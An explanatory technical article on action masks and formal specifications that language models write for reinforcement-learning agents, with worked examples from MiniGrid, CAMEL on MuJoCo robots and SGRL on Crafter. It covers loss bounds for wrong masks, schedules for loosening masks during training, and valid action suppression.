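# Action masks and formal specifications written by language models for reinforcement-learning agents, and how far they can be trusted

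## Action masks, formal specifications and what it means to trust them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. Learning is slow when rewards are rare, because the agent has to succeed by chance before it has anything to learn from. People have long sped up learning by giving the agent rules about which actions to leave out and formal descriptions of what counts as progress. Such advice is a prior, because it steers what the agent tries first. Since about 2024, researchers have had large language models write these priors as code or logic. A model can produce a formula in seconds, but checking whether it is right takes longer, and "right" can mean several things.

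### One small task

In the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a small grid world from the MiniGrid collection, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green goal square. It has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens or closes a door) and done. Drop and done have no use in this task. The reward for a successful run is 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the permitted steps used, so reaching the goal after half the steps gives 0.55. A failed run gets 0 even if the agent opened the door, so until its first success the agent receives no reward for partial progress.

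The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines it by five components: the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A state here consists of the agent's position and direction, the key's location, and whether the door is open, closed or locked. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

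### What a mask does inside the agent

An action mask is a rule that determines which actions the agent may choose in each situation. In the key task, a sensible mask removes "pick up" whenever the square ahead is empty.

Most agents of this type use a neural network that gives every action a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Suppose the agent faces an empty square and the network scores "pick up", "forward" and "turn left" at 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The untrained agent would try to pick something up from the empty square about two thirds of the time. Masking "pick up" leaves 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities become 0.73 for "forward" and 0.27 for "turn left". *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy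 Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) explains that, in code, the mask replaces the unwanted action's score with a huge negative number, such as minus 100 million, whose exponential is effectively zero.

The mask also changes what the agent learns. Suppose the agent takes "forward" and the run goes well. Without the mask, training pushes the three scores in the proportions −0.67, +0.76 and −0.09. With the mask, the proportions are 0, +0.27 and −0.27, so the masked score receives no signal. Huang and Ontañón proved that this is still a valid update for the masked policy, and it is what one wants when the mask is correct. But if the mask wrongly removes a useful action, the agent never tries that action and never collects evidence that it was useful, so training alone will not correct the error. This problem arises with a hard mask, which removes actions outright. A soft mask allows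 them again with some probability or after some time.

### Why masks speed up exploration

If an agent chooses actions at random and only one particular sequence of ten actions leads to the reward, seven available actions give it a 1 in 282 million chance of finding that sequence (7^10 is about 282 million). Removing only "drop" and "done" improves the chance to about 1 in 9.8 million, and leaving just three actions improves it to about 1 in 59,000. Real tasks usually have many successful sequences, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty, but the ratio between them gives a fair idea of why people use action masks.

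The three allowed actions cannot stay the same throughout the key task. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) cut MiniGrid's seven actions to turning and moving forward, which was enough because its tasks needed only navigation. The same fixed mask would make the key task impossible. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) handles a larger, related task by switching masks: left, right and forward while the agent walks to a door, then left, right and toggle once it stands next to it. The agent still has three choices at every step, but the mask now depends on a correct judgement of which stage the agent has reached.

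The best-known measurements of the speed-up come from Huang and Ontañón, who trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game on maps of increasing size. A random choice of which unit to command is valid 1 time in 8 on the smallest map, which is 4 by 4 squares, and 1 time in 288 on a 24 by 24 map. Agents with a mask on unit selection reached the full return of 40 on every map. Agents that instead received a penalty for invalid choices reached 40 only on the smallest map and with one particular penalty size, and their average return never rose above 1 on any larger map. The mask came from the rules of the game, so it could not remove a move that the agent needed, but a mask written from a task description might.

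### What a wrong hard mask costs

Let $V(s)$ be the expected return of the best possible policy from state s, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. The best action in s has $Q(s,a) = V(s)$. A mask's one-step loss in state s is $V(s)$ minus the highest $Q(s,b)$ among the actions b it allows. Let δ be the largest one-step loss in any state.

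Consider an agent that always takes the allowed action with the highest Q, and write $W(s)$ for its expected return. Its total loss splits into two parts:

$$V(s) - W(s) = [V(s) - Q(s,b)] + [Q(s,b) - W(s)]$$

The bracket on the left is the one-step loss, which is at most δ. In the bracket on the right both terms start with the same action b and collect the same immediate reward, so they differ only from the next state onward, and that difference is γ times the expected gap between V and W there. If D is the largest gap in any state, then D ≤ δ + γD, and therefore

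$$D \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The best policy under the mask does at least as well as this simple one, so the bound covers it too. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 0.05 / 0.01 = 5. If the mask leaves an optimal action available in every state, even as the only action, δ is zero and the best masked policy achieves the true optimum.

Zhou and Mannor (2025), in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space*, prove the same bound from an exact identity, the performance difference lemma. By this identity, the loss equals the average one-step loss over the states the masked agent visits (discounted, so that early states count more), divided by 1 − γ. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) gives a short proof of a general version, which adds and subtracts the discounted value of the next state at every step so that successive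 terms cancel. The identity is more informative than the bound because it excludes bad rules for states the agent never enters, which the bound counts in full.

The significance of a loss of 5 depends on the task's rewards. In a task with a reward of up to 1 per step, the discounted return can reach 100, so a loss of 5 is modest. In the key task, the return for a whole run is at most 1, so a bound of 5 on the loss doesn't rule out any outcome.

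The division by 1 − γ matters because a masking error that loses little in a single step can make the whole task fail when the mask applies at every step. Suppose that the reward is simplified to a flat 1 at the goal, that γ = 0.99, and that the agent stands at the locked door with the key in hand, where the best policy is worth 0.9. A faulty mask has removed "toggle", so the best remaining choice is to waste a step, for instance by walking into the door. Since Q assumes optimal behaviour afterwards (toggle included), that choice is worth 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, and the one-step loss is only 0.009. But the mask also removes "toggle" at every later step, so the agent never gets through the door and loses the entire 0.9, which is exactly 0.009 / 0.01.

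The bound applies to the best policy that the mask permits. It doesn't cover how fast the agent finds that policy, although faster learning is why people use masks. Zhou and Mannor combine both effects in one formula for the simplest case, a problem with a single state. Over N rounds, the total shortfall is at most a constant times the square root of (number of actions × N × log N), plus N times the expected loss from missing the best action. Going from seven actions to three shrinks the square-root term by about a third. The other term grows in proportion to N, so a slightly wrong mask can help in a short training run but hurt in a long one. That seems to me the best argument for loosening masks as training goes on.

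### False blocks, missed blocks

A mask can make two kinds of error. A false block forbids an action that the agent should have, like "toggle" at the locked door. A missed block allows an action that the mask should have removed, like "pick up" in front of an empty square. Which error matters more depends on what the mask is for.

In an efficiency mask, which is meant to save time, a missed block wastes some tries, but the agent still learns to avoid the useless action, as it would without a mask. A false block is worse because it can put the goal out of reach. In a safety mask, a missed block is worse. If the grid has lava squares, for example, a missed block may let the agent walk into the lava, while a false block causes a detour or, at worst, a failed task. A writer who is unsure about a rule should therefore allow the action in an efficiency mask and forbid it in a safety mask. A single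 accuracy figure for a mask does not distinguish between the two kinds of error.

With enough information about the environment, one can rule out false blocks by proof. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) compares the value the agent can secure from a state in the worst case with the value an action could lead to in the best case. If the action's best case is below the state's worst case, no optimal policy takes the action, so removing it does not lower the return the agent can achieve. The method needs a model of the environment good enough to compute both values.

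### Writing down what counts as progress

A mask restricts which actions the agent can take but does not define its goal. That requires a specification, a statement in a formal language of what the agent should achieve or avoid.

A reward machine is a finite-state automaton that tracks progress through a task and gives rewards on its transitions. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it by a set of states, a starting state, a set of terminal states, a rule for moving between states and a rule for assigning rewards. For the key task it could have four states: no key, key in hand, door open and finished. The machine moves from "no key" to "key in hand" when the fact "has key" becomes true, and might give a reward of 0.1 for that step and the full reward of 1 only for reaching the goal. The agent has to see the machine's current state as well as the grid, because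 the same square can earn different rewards at different stages.

The machine takes only symbolic facts as input, such as "has key" or "door open". A labelling function, which is code that takes the raw environment state, determines which of these facts hold at each moment. Every formal specification for these agents depends on such a function, which tends to get less attention than the logic that uses it.

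Behaviour trees do a similar job, using a tree of conditions and actions to select the active subtask. The program re-evaluates the tree at every step, and each node returns success, failure or "running". So if the agent opens the door and then closes it again, the tree returns to the door subtask.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends ordinary logic to describe sequences, using the operators X ("at the next step"), G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). "F at_goal" requires the agent to reach the goal at some point. "G ¬in_lava" forbids it from ever entering the lava, and "G (toggle → has_key)" allows it to toggle only while it has the key. The lava and toggle formulas are safety properties, which means that any run that violates one does so at a definite moment. The goal formula is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually. *Follow the STARs* (Anand,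 Nayak and colleagues, 2025) notes that liveness properties are harder to enforce while an agent is running, because no finite stretch of failure proves that success will never come.

A shield is a component, built from a safety specification, that blocks actions which would violate it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two designs. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, which makes it a hard mask, or replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe. A good shield also blocks actions that would lead to a violation later. In the paper's example, a water tank holds 100 litres, and its valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds while up to 2 litres flow in per second. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. For the same reason, a shield on a slippery grid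 has to stop the agent some way short of the lava.

To look ahead, the shield needs a description of how the environment behaves. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield prevents every violation and blocks no action unnecessarily, provided this description covers everything the real environment can do. If the tank fills at 3 litres per second and the description doesn't allow for that rate, the tank can overflow even though the proof is correct. Generating the description with a program can lower that risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for MiniGrid tasks with lava or an adversary. One function call produces the description, and the user need not write or even read it. The user then has to trust the generator instead of the person who would have written the description.

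An SMT solver, such as the widely used Z3, is a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical constraints or proves that there are none. To apply one to the key task, someone first writes a symbolic environment model, which describes in logic what each action does. For example, if the agent moves forward and the square ahead is free, its position changes by one. The solver can then search for a 20-step run in which the agent reaches the goal without ever holding the key. If it finds one, the key is not necessary. If it proves that none exists, the key is necessary in every 20-step run of the model that reaches the goal, which no number of test runs could establish. The proof does not cover 21-step runs or grids that differ from the model.

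### Where the rules came from before

Until recently, people supplied nearly all action masks and formal specifications. In games, the engine contains the list of legal moves, and the agents that played StarCraft II and Dota 2 (which had 1,837,080 possible actions) used masks based on that list. Elsewhere, designers removed actions by hand. For example, the designers of a Minecraft training environment removed "sneak". Experts wrote reward machines or translated them from other formal languages, though Toro Icarte and colleagues also point to methods that learn reward machines from data.

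In other work, the agent learns part of the mask. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from constraints and action preconditions that a person provides, such as the Sudoku rule against repeating a digit in a row, and train a network to recognise from the image which symbolic facts hold. The only supervision is whether a move broke a constraint. On a 5 by 5 Sudoku with handwritten digits, 2.5% of their agent's training episodes contained a violation, compared with 100% for a standard agent. They leave the case of unknown or incorrect constraints to future work. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, use no expert and let the agent find the mask by trying actions. An invalid attempt ends the useful part of the episode but reveals an exact score. If validity depends linearly on d known features,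 an agent that never repeats an avoidable mistake makes at most d mistakes.

Each of these sources relies on the game engine, an expert or the environment's own response. A language model that writes a mask from a task description has been trained on plenty of text about keys and doors, but it has usually never interacted with the particular grid the mask is for. The practice is also new. Potteiger and colleagues reported in May 2026 that they had found very few works that use language models for action masking rather than for rewards.

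### Five claims that people run together

People who call a generated formula "verified" may be making any of five claims about it. The formula might, for example, encode the rule that the agent should toggle the door only when it is holding the key.

The weakest claim is that the specification parses. Any parser will reject "G (toggle → has_key", for example, because it lacks a closing bracket. Parsing shows only that the text is a well-formed formula.

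A stronger claim is that the formula is satisfiable and non-trivial, meaning that at least one run obeys it and at least one breaks it. No run can satisfy "F has_key ∧ G ¬has_key", because it requires the agent to get the key at some point and never have it. The opposite defect is harder to spot. Every run satisfies "G (door_open → F door_open)", because "eventually" (F) includes the present moment, but the formula is easy to misread as requiring an open door to stay open. A solver can catch both defects.

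A formula is semantically correct if it means what its author intended. If the rule were changed to "G (toggle → F has_key)", it would still parse, and some runs would satisfy it while others would violate it, but it would let the agent toggle the door before fetching the key. A solver can't detect this mistake unless someone gives it a second statement of the intent to compare against, and that statement may also contain errors. A close reading of the formula can reveal the mistake, as can a test run in which the agent toggles too early.

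The symbols in a specification must also match the environment. MiniGrid stores a door's state as 0 for open, 1 for closed and 2 for locked. A labelling function that outputs "door open" whenever the value is not 2 will label a closed door as open, and even a correct reward machine will then reward the agent for a door it cannot walk through. Checking the formula will not reveal this error, because the error is in the labelling function.

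The last claim, and the one most users care about, is that the trained agent behaves as intended. Correct logic does not guarantee this, because the agent may fail to learn the task or may depend on the mask in ways that show only when the mask is removed. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest. A high success rate is also weak evidence that the logic was right, since an agent can reach the goal in every run under an efficiency mask that fails to block many useless actions, having learned to ignore them by itself.

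## CAMEL and SGRL: masks that are loosened during training

A mask that a language model writes from a task description is likely to block some actions it should allow, and a hard mask would block them permanently. Two systems from 2025 therefore loosen the mask during training. CAMEL does this for simulated robots with continuous actions, and SGRL for a survival game with 17 discrete actions.

### CAMEL: a window around a simple controller

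*CAMEL* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. An action is a list of torques, one per joint, each between −1 and 1. CAMEL's mask sets a lower and an upper limit on each joint's torque, because there are infinitely many possible torques and a mask cannot list the allowed ones.

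The limits come from a controller, a Python function of fewer than 100 lines that turns the robot's state into torques. Google's Gemini 2.0 wrote the controller from a prompt that contained the simulator's description of the robot's body and information about the observations. The prompt also suggested some steps, such as starting with forward movement and then adding rules for balance. The Hopper controller pushes joints towards target angles and brakes them when they move fast. Gemini fixed all the target angles and the strengths of the pushing and braking, so the controller cannot adapt if they are wrong.

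While the mask applies, the agent may choose only torques within 0.3 of the controller's output. This window covers at most 30% of each joint's range, and so at most 2.7% (0.3 cubed) of the possible actions for Hopper's three joints together. If the controller is roughly right, the agent searches a small region around useful behaviour, but the mask blocks the right action if the controller is off by more than 0.3 at any joint.

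The return was a poor guide to which controller to use, because a Hopper that stands still for a whole episode collects about 1,000, while one that hops forward unsteadily may collect less but be closer to what the agent has to learn. Zhao and colleagues therefore generated five candidates per robot, ran each for one episode and had people watch the videos. For Hopper they chose a controller with a return of 408, although the highest return was 1,007. For Walker2d they chose 225 over 1,021, and for Ant 382 over 612. People checked these masks by judging how one run looked, and Zhao and colleagues report no test of whether the window contained the torques that a good policy needs.

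### The learning algorithm

CAMEL uses a modified version of TD3, an algorithm that trains two kinds of neural network. An actor chooses the action, and two critics each estimate Q, the expected return from taking it. TD3 uses the lower of the two estimates, because learned estimates of Q tend to be too high. One round of training works as follows:

1. The controller computes its torques, and the program sets the limits 0.3 below and 0.3 above them.
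2. With probability 1 − ε, the program discards these limits and uses the full range instead.
3. The actor receives the state and the limits, and outputs a number x for each joint. The program maps x into the interval between the limits, adds random noise for exploration and applies the resulting torque.
4. The program stores the state, the limits, the action, the reward and the next state.
5. It draws a batch of stored steps and trains the critics to predict the reward plus γ times the lower Q estimate for the next state.
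6. Every few rounds, it also shifts the actor towards torques that a critic rates more highly, using the limits stored with each step.

Zhao and colleagues call this version "masking-aware" because the actor receives the limits as input. The same x maps to different torques under different limits, so without them the actor could not determine which torque its output would produce. The noise comes after the mapping, so a torque can fall slightly outside the window even when the mask applies.

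The probability ε that the mask applies falls in a straight line over the first 20% of training:

$$\epsilon_t = \max\left(1 - \frac{t}{0.2\,T},\ 0\right)$$

Here t is the current step and T the total number of steps. In a run of one million steps, the mask would apply at every step in the beginning, at half the steps around step 100,000 and never after step 200,000. Over the whole run it would apply at only 10% of steps. (One sentence in the paper has the probability the wrong way round, but the algorithm and this formula agree with each other.)

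The mapping from x to a torque a, with lower limit l and upper limit u, is

$$a = x \cdot \frac{u-l}{2} + \frac{u+l}{2}$$

Zhao and colleagues state that x lies between 0 and 1, but the formula covers the whole interval only if x runs from −1 to 1. If the controller's output is 0.2 and the limits are −0.1 and 0.5, then x = 0 gives 0.2 and x = 1 gives 0.5, so the agent can never use the lower half of the window. Even with the mask off, it could never apply a negative torque. The stated range is almost certainly a misprint, because CAMEL builds on the TD3 code in CleanRL, a library of reinforcement-learning programs, where the actor's last function is tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1. Still, someone who rebuilt CAMEL from the printed description would block half of every window and get no error message.

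### What the decay protects against

Zhao and colleagues ran each condition ten times, changing only the random seed. Every 1,000 steps, they tested the agent for three episodes without the mask.

In two control experiments, Zhao and colleagues replaced the language model's controller. One used expert agents with returns of about 3,245 on Hopper, 3,965 on Walker2d and 5,241 on Ant. With the full CAMEL method, agents that trained inside the expert's window kept improving in tests without a mask as ε fell. With both the decay of ε and the actor's view of the limits removed, the agents came to depend entirely on the expert's mask.

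The other control used a random policy, so the window had nothing to do with the task. The full method reached final returns close to those of ordinary TD3, while agents without the two mechanisms failed to learn anything effective. This is good evidence that CAMEL can recover from a very bad mask, but it doesn't show how much of the recovery comes from the decay, because Zhao and colleagues removed both mechanisms together. The decay must account for a good part of it, though, since an agent that can see a useless window is still limited to the actions inside it.

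Results with the language model's controllers varied by robot. On Ant, CAMEL performed close to the expert-mask condition, although the controller's own return of 382 was about 7% of the expert's. On Hopper, CAMEL fell between the expert mask and ordinary TD3, and on Walker2d it did no better than ordinary TD3. The Walker2d controller only stood or tilted, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model could not infer how two legs should alternate. A narrow window around a standing posture probably excludes most of the torques needed for walking. The decay limited the damage, but since the mask brought no gain on Walker2d, it was hardly worth the effort of writing it and watching five videos.

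### SGRL: one mask per goal

*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced SGRL (Structured Goal-guided Reinforcement Learning) and tested it on Crafter and on Craftax-Classic, a much faster reimplementation of the same game. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and water, and fights monsters. Its 22 achievements are arranged in up to eight levels of dependency. Collecting a diamond is at the deepest level because the player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, stone, coal and iron.

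A language model, DeepSeek-R1, writes a Python function that reads a text description of the current situation and returns three goals with priority weights. The model first designs the function's structure and writes the code, then reviews it, labels it "good" or "bad", and rewrites it if necessary. Every two million steps, a model updates the priority weights based on what the agent has achieved, without changing the rest of the code. The agent receives the goals as an additional input.

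A second model, DeepSeek-V3, writes the masks. For each goal, it gives every action a yes or a no, and the program stores these answers to reuse when the goal comes back. In the prompt's examples, the relevant actions for "mine iron" are the four movements and "do", which covers mining, chopping, drinking and attacking. For "make stone pickaxe", they are the four movements and the action that makes the pickaxe. For "sleep", only "sleep" is relevant.

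These masks depend on the goal, not on the agent's situation. The pickaxe mask leaves out "do", so an agent with only that goal could not gather a missing stone or hit back at a zombie. The prompt assumes that the agent can already carry out the goal, which depends on the goal function. Qi and colleagues describe a review step for the goal function's code but none for the masks, and they do not count how often the masks wrongly block or wrongly allow an action.

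The agent usually has several goals at once, and SGRL allows an action if it is relevant to any of them:

$$M_j = \max_i\, m_j(g_i)$$

Here, $m_j(g_i)$ is 1 if action j is relevant to goal i and 0 otherwise. With the three example goals, the agent may use seven of the 17 actions: the four movements, "do", "sleep" and the pickaxe action. Taking the union reduces false blocks, because an action is blocked only if every goal's mask excludes it, but it also lets more irrelevant actions through.

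### A mask that starts off

SGRL gives each blocked action a chance ξ of being available again at each step. It draws separately for every action, so with ten blocked actions and ξ = 0.5, about five return at any one time. CAMEL, by contrast, makes a single draw that keeps or lifts the whole window. The value of ξ follows a cosine schedule:

$$\xi(t) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{0.4T}\right) & \text{for } t < 0.4T \\ \tfrac12\left(1-\cos\frac{\pi (t-0.4T)}{0.4T}\right) & \text{for } 0.4T \le t < 0.8T \\ 1 & \text{for } t \ge 0.8T \end{cases}$$

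At t = 0 the cosine is 1, so ξ is 1 and the mask is off, leaving every blocked action available. ξ falls to 0.5 at 20% of training and to 0 at 40%, where the mask is strict. The mask then loosens again, with ξ passing 0.5 at 60% and reaching 1 at 80%, after which the mask stays off. ξ averages 0.6 over the whole run and is below 0.1 only between about 32% and 48% of training, although Qi and colleagues write that the schedule lets blocked actions through with "a small probability".

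Qi and colleagues also tried a straight line from 0 to 1, an exponential rise from 0 towards 1, and a three-stage version that replaces the cosine curves with straight lines. The following table gives the probability that a blocked action is available under CAMEL and under three of SGRL's schedules. It leaves out the exponential schedule, which depends on a time constant that they do not report.

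| Share of training completed | CAMEL | SGRL, cosine | SGRL, three-stage linear | SGRL, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### What SGRL gained from its mask

The usual score for Crafter is a kind of geometric mean of the 22 success rates, which gives heavy weight to rare achievements. Raising an achievement from 0% to 1% of episodes adds as much to the score as raising another from 49% to 99%. SGRL scored 33.8% on Craftax-Classic after five million steps, averaged over five seeds. Two earlier methods that query a language model during training, AdaRefiner and ELLM, scored 28.5% and 28.4%. PPO, the standard learning algorithm that all three build on, scored 24.8%, and human experts score 50.5%. SGRL was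 the only trained agent to collect a diamond. On Crafter it scored 30.5%, compared with 28.2% for AdaRefiner and 18.5% for PPO.

SGRL's total reward on Craftax-Classic stood out much less, at 13.0 compared with 11.9 for PPO. Each achievement counts about equally towards the reward, however hard it is. SGRL ran at about 1,850 steps per second, compared with 30 for AdaRefiner and 13,530 for PPO. It is faster than AdaRefiner because it rarely calls the language model.

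Only part of the higher score comes from the mask. Qi and colleagues also trained versions of SGRL without it, with a mask that stays strict throughout, and without priority weights:

| Version | Score at 5 million steps | Score at 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| SGRL, cosine schedule | 33.8% | 43.9% |
| Strict mask throughout | 34.2% | 38.5% |
| No mask | 30.9% | 40.0% |
| No priority weights | 30.4% | 35.3% |

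Even without a mask, SGRL beat PPO by 6.1 points at five million steps, and the mask added another 2.9. The strict mask beat no mask by 3.3 points at five million steps but fell 1.5 points behind at ten million. The theory predicts this pattern for a slightly wrong mask, but the reversal is weak evidence because scores at ten million steps vary by about 2 points between seeds. The loosened mask's 5.4-point lead over the strict one is more reliable.

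### When to loosen

Of the four schedules compared, the cosine version did best on the two hardest achievements, making an iron pickaxe and collecting a diamond. The linear version reached achievements at the seventh level sooner but then plateaued. The three-stage linear version kept up with the cosine version early but fell behind later. Only the exponential version had not collected a diamond by ten million steps, which Qi and colleagues attribute to its removing the guidance too soon.

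Their explanations for the other differences are less convincing. They suggest that the linear schedule restricts exploration too early, but it is no stricter than the cosine schedule at 40% of training. They also suggest that the three-stage linear schedule changes too abruptly, but the two three-stage schedules never differ by more than about 0.11 in ξ. Such a small difference probably would not have a large effect on learning, and with five seeds some of the gap may be chance.

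It is also unclear how strict the mask was when the agent found its first diamond, at 3.7 million steps, because Qi and colleagues list runs of both five and ten million steps. In the longer run, 3.7 million steps is 37% of training and ξ is about 0.01, so the mask would still have been nearly strict. In the shorter run, ξ is about 0.95 and the mask would have been almost gone.

Evidence from another system suggests that the best time for guidance depends on the task. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to watch replays of the agent and another to write a rule-based policy, whose output the program adds to the agent's action for a limited time. On a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, 3,000 steps of guidance were enough for the agent to succeed at once.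 Starting earlier worked better. If the guidance was too short, the guided steps were too small a share of the agent's memory, and if it was too long, it kept the agent from finding something better. On a humanoid robot with 17 joints, guidance helped only after the robot had learned basic balance, at around 700,000 steps. Ma and colleagues also prove that the guiding policy need not be optimal, as long as it does better than the agent's current policy whenever it intervenes, but a fixed schedule does not check whether this is still true.

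Most schedules nevertheless loosen the mask according to training time. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), which trains agents to defend computer networks, the mask loses 25% of its strength at every training interval after episode 32. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026), a robot's teacher instead gives less advice as the reward improves. The reward hovered around 2 while the robot was stuck and passed 3 once it was learning reliably, so the designers set the threshold at 3. This seems a better rule for a mask of unknown quality, but it also needs a time limit. Otherwise, if a false block is keeping the reward from improving, the mask would stay strict when it should loosen.

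### What an agent learns without a mask, and with one

When a schedule turns the mask off, the agent can again choose all the useless actions. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) identified a way this can harm learning, which they call valid action suppression. It affects actions that are useless almost everywhere but essential in a few places, such as "toggle" in the key task. An agent without a mask tries "toggle" in many squares, gets nothing from it and lowers the action's score. Because one network computes the scores for all states, the score also falls at the locked door, which the agent has not yet reached. By the time the agent gets there, it hardly ever tries "toggle", the one action it needs.

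Their proof uses a simplified network. The score of action a in state s is the product φ(s)·w, where φ(s) is a list of features that describe the state and w is a list of weights belonging to the action. When training lowers the score in a visited state, it subtracts a multiple of that state's features from w. This also lowers the score in an unvisited state s*, provided that its features resemble those of the visited states. If K is the total fall in the score at s* and n is the number of actions, then

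$$\pi(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

The left side is the probability that the agent chooses a in s*. With 43 actions it starts at 1/43, or about 0.023, and a fall of 5.5 in the score lowers it below 0.0001. A common remedy is to give the agent a bonus for varying its choices. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that such a bonus keeps the probability above zero, but the guaranteed minimum is tiny. With a maximum reward of 1 and the settings they used for one of their agents, it is e to the power −10,000.

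They tested the prediction on the full version of Craftax, which has 43 actions and nine floors. The action "descend" works only on a ladder, and only after the player has killed eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps. With a mask taken from the game's rules, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

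The agents without a mask eventually recovered. After a billion steps, the largest network reached a return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. On Craftax-Classic, which has no "descend" action, the same network did slightly better without a mask (19.2 against 18.9). Suppression therefore mainly delays learning, but the delay matters to anyone who cannot train for a billion steps. SGRL's schedule leaves the mask off early in training, when suppression sets in. Neither group tested whether this harms SGRL, whose runs were at least a hundred times shorter.

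### What happens when the mask is withdrawn

Agents trained with a strict mask have the opposite problem. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask after training, the return on Craftax fell to −0.9 for all three types of network they tried. The game deducts 0.1 for each lost health point, so an agent that loses nine points and achieves nothing scores −0.9. In a simpler task with corridors and doors, the return fell from at least 0.9 to between 0.1 and 0.3.

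The masked agent had never needed to learn where "descend" is valid. In states where it was invalid, the network still gave it a probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, and only the mask stopped the agent from choosing it. The network's internal features were also similar whether or not the action was valid, with a correlation of about 0.8.

Huang and Ontañón measured a milder decline in their strategy game, although on the 16 by 16 map about 165 of at most 200 actions per episode selected a square with no unit on it. Their agents had to repeat a short harvesting routine, which can still work when many steps are wasted, whereas a Craftax player who wastes most steps starves or dies in a fight.

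As a remedy, Zabounidis and colleagues trained the network to predict which actions are valid, alongside its main task, and used these predictions in place of the mask after training. The return depended on how they weighted the prediction errors. With a standard method that treats all actions alike, the largest network's return was 21.2. When they gave more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour most, it was 43.2, close to the 43.9 of an agent that never had a mask. With the true mask, the same agent reached 48.8.

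The predictor learns from correct validity labels, which the researchers coded by hand from the game's rules. A language model's mask is not guaranteed to be correct. If the predictor were trained on SGRL's masks, it would learn to block any valid actions that they wrongly block.

Gradual loosening avoids the sudden collapse in a different way. While the mask applies only part of the time, the agent tries some of the blocked actions, sees what they do and adjusts their scores. CAMEL's random-mask experiment shows that this can work, but it doesn't always. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), agents for network defence learned to imitate a language model's choices through an additional training signal. When the signal faded, their performance dropped below the language model's own, and a slower fade only slowed the decline.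 That system used imitation and no mask, but its result suggests that under any schedule, the agent may lose what the guidance gave it faster than it learns to do without it.

### Why loosening suits efficiency masks and not safety masks

Loosening a mask can correct false blocks. If a mask wrongly removes "toggle" at the locked door and ξ is 0.1, an agent that spends 20 steps there has an 88% chance of having "toggle" available at least once. If the agent picks it, it gets evidence that it could not have gotten under a hard mask. Once the mask is completely off, it stops limiting the best policy the agent can reach, so the loss bound for a wrong hard mask no longer applies.

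If the schedule starts strict, a wrongly blocked action may still have a usable score when the mask is loosened. Training does not directly lower the score while the action is blocked, whereas an agent without a mask might have suppressed the action by then. The agent still needs enough time to use the action, and SGRL's schedule gives it full freedom only in the last fifth of training, after many steps of training without it.

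Loosening a mask can't correct its failures to block bad actions, because it only adds actions. That is tolerable in an efficiency mask, but with a safety mask the agent would have to learn from the accidents the mask was meant to prevent. SGRL's schedule would leave a lava mask off at the start of training, when the agent has learned the least about lava. CAMEL's would drop it for the last 80% of training and for all use afterwards.

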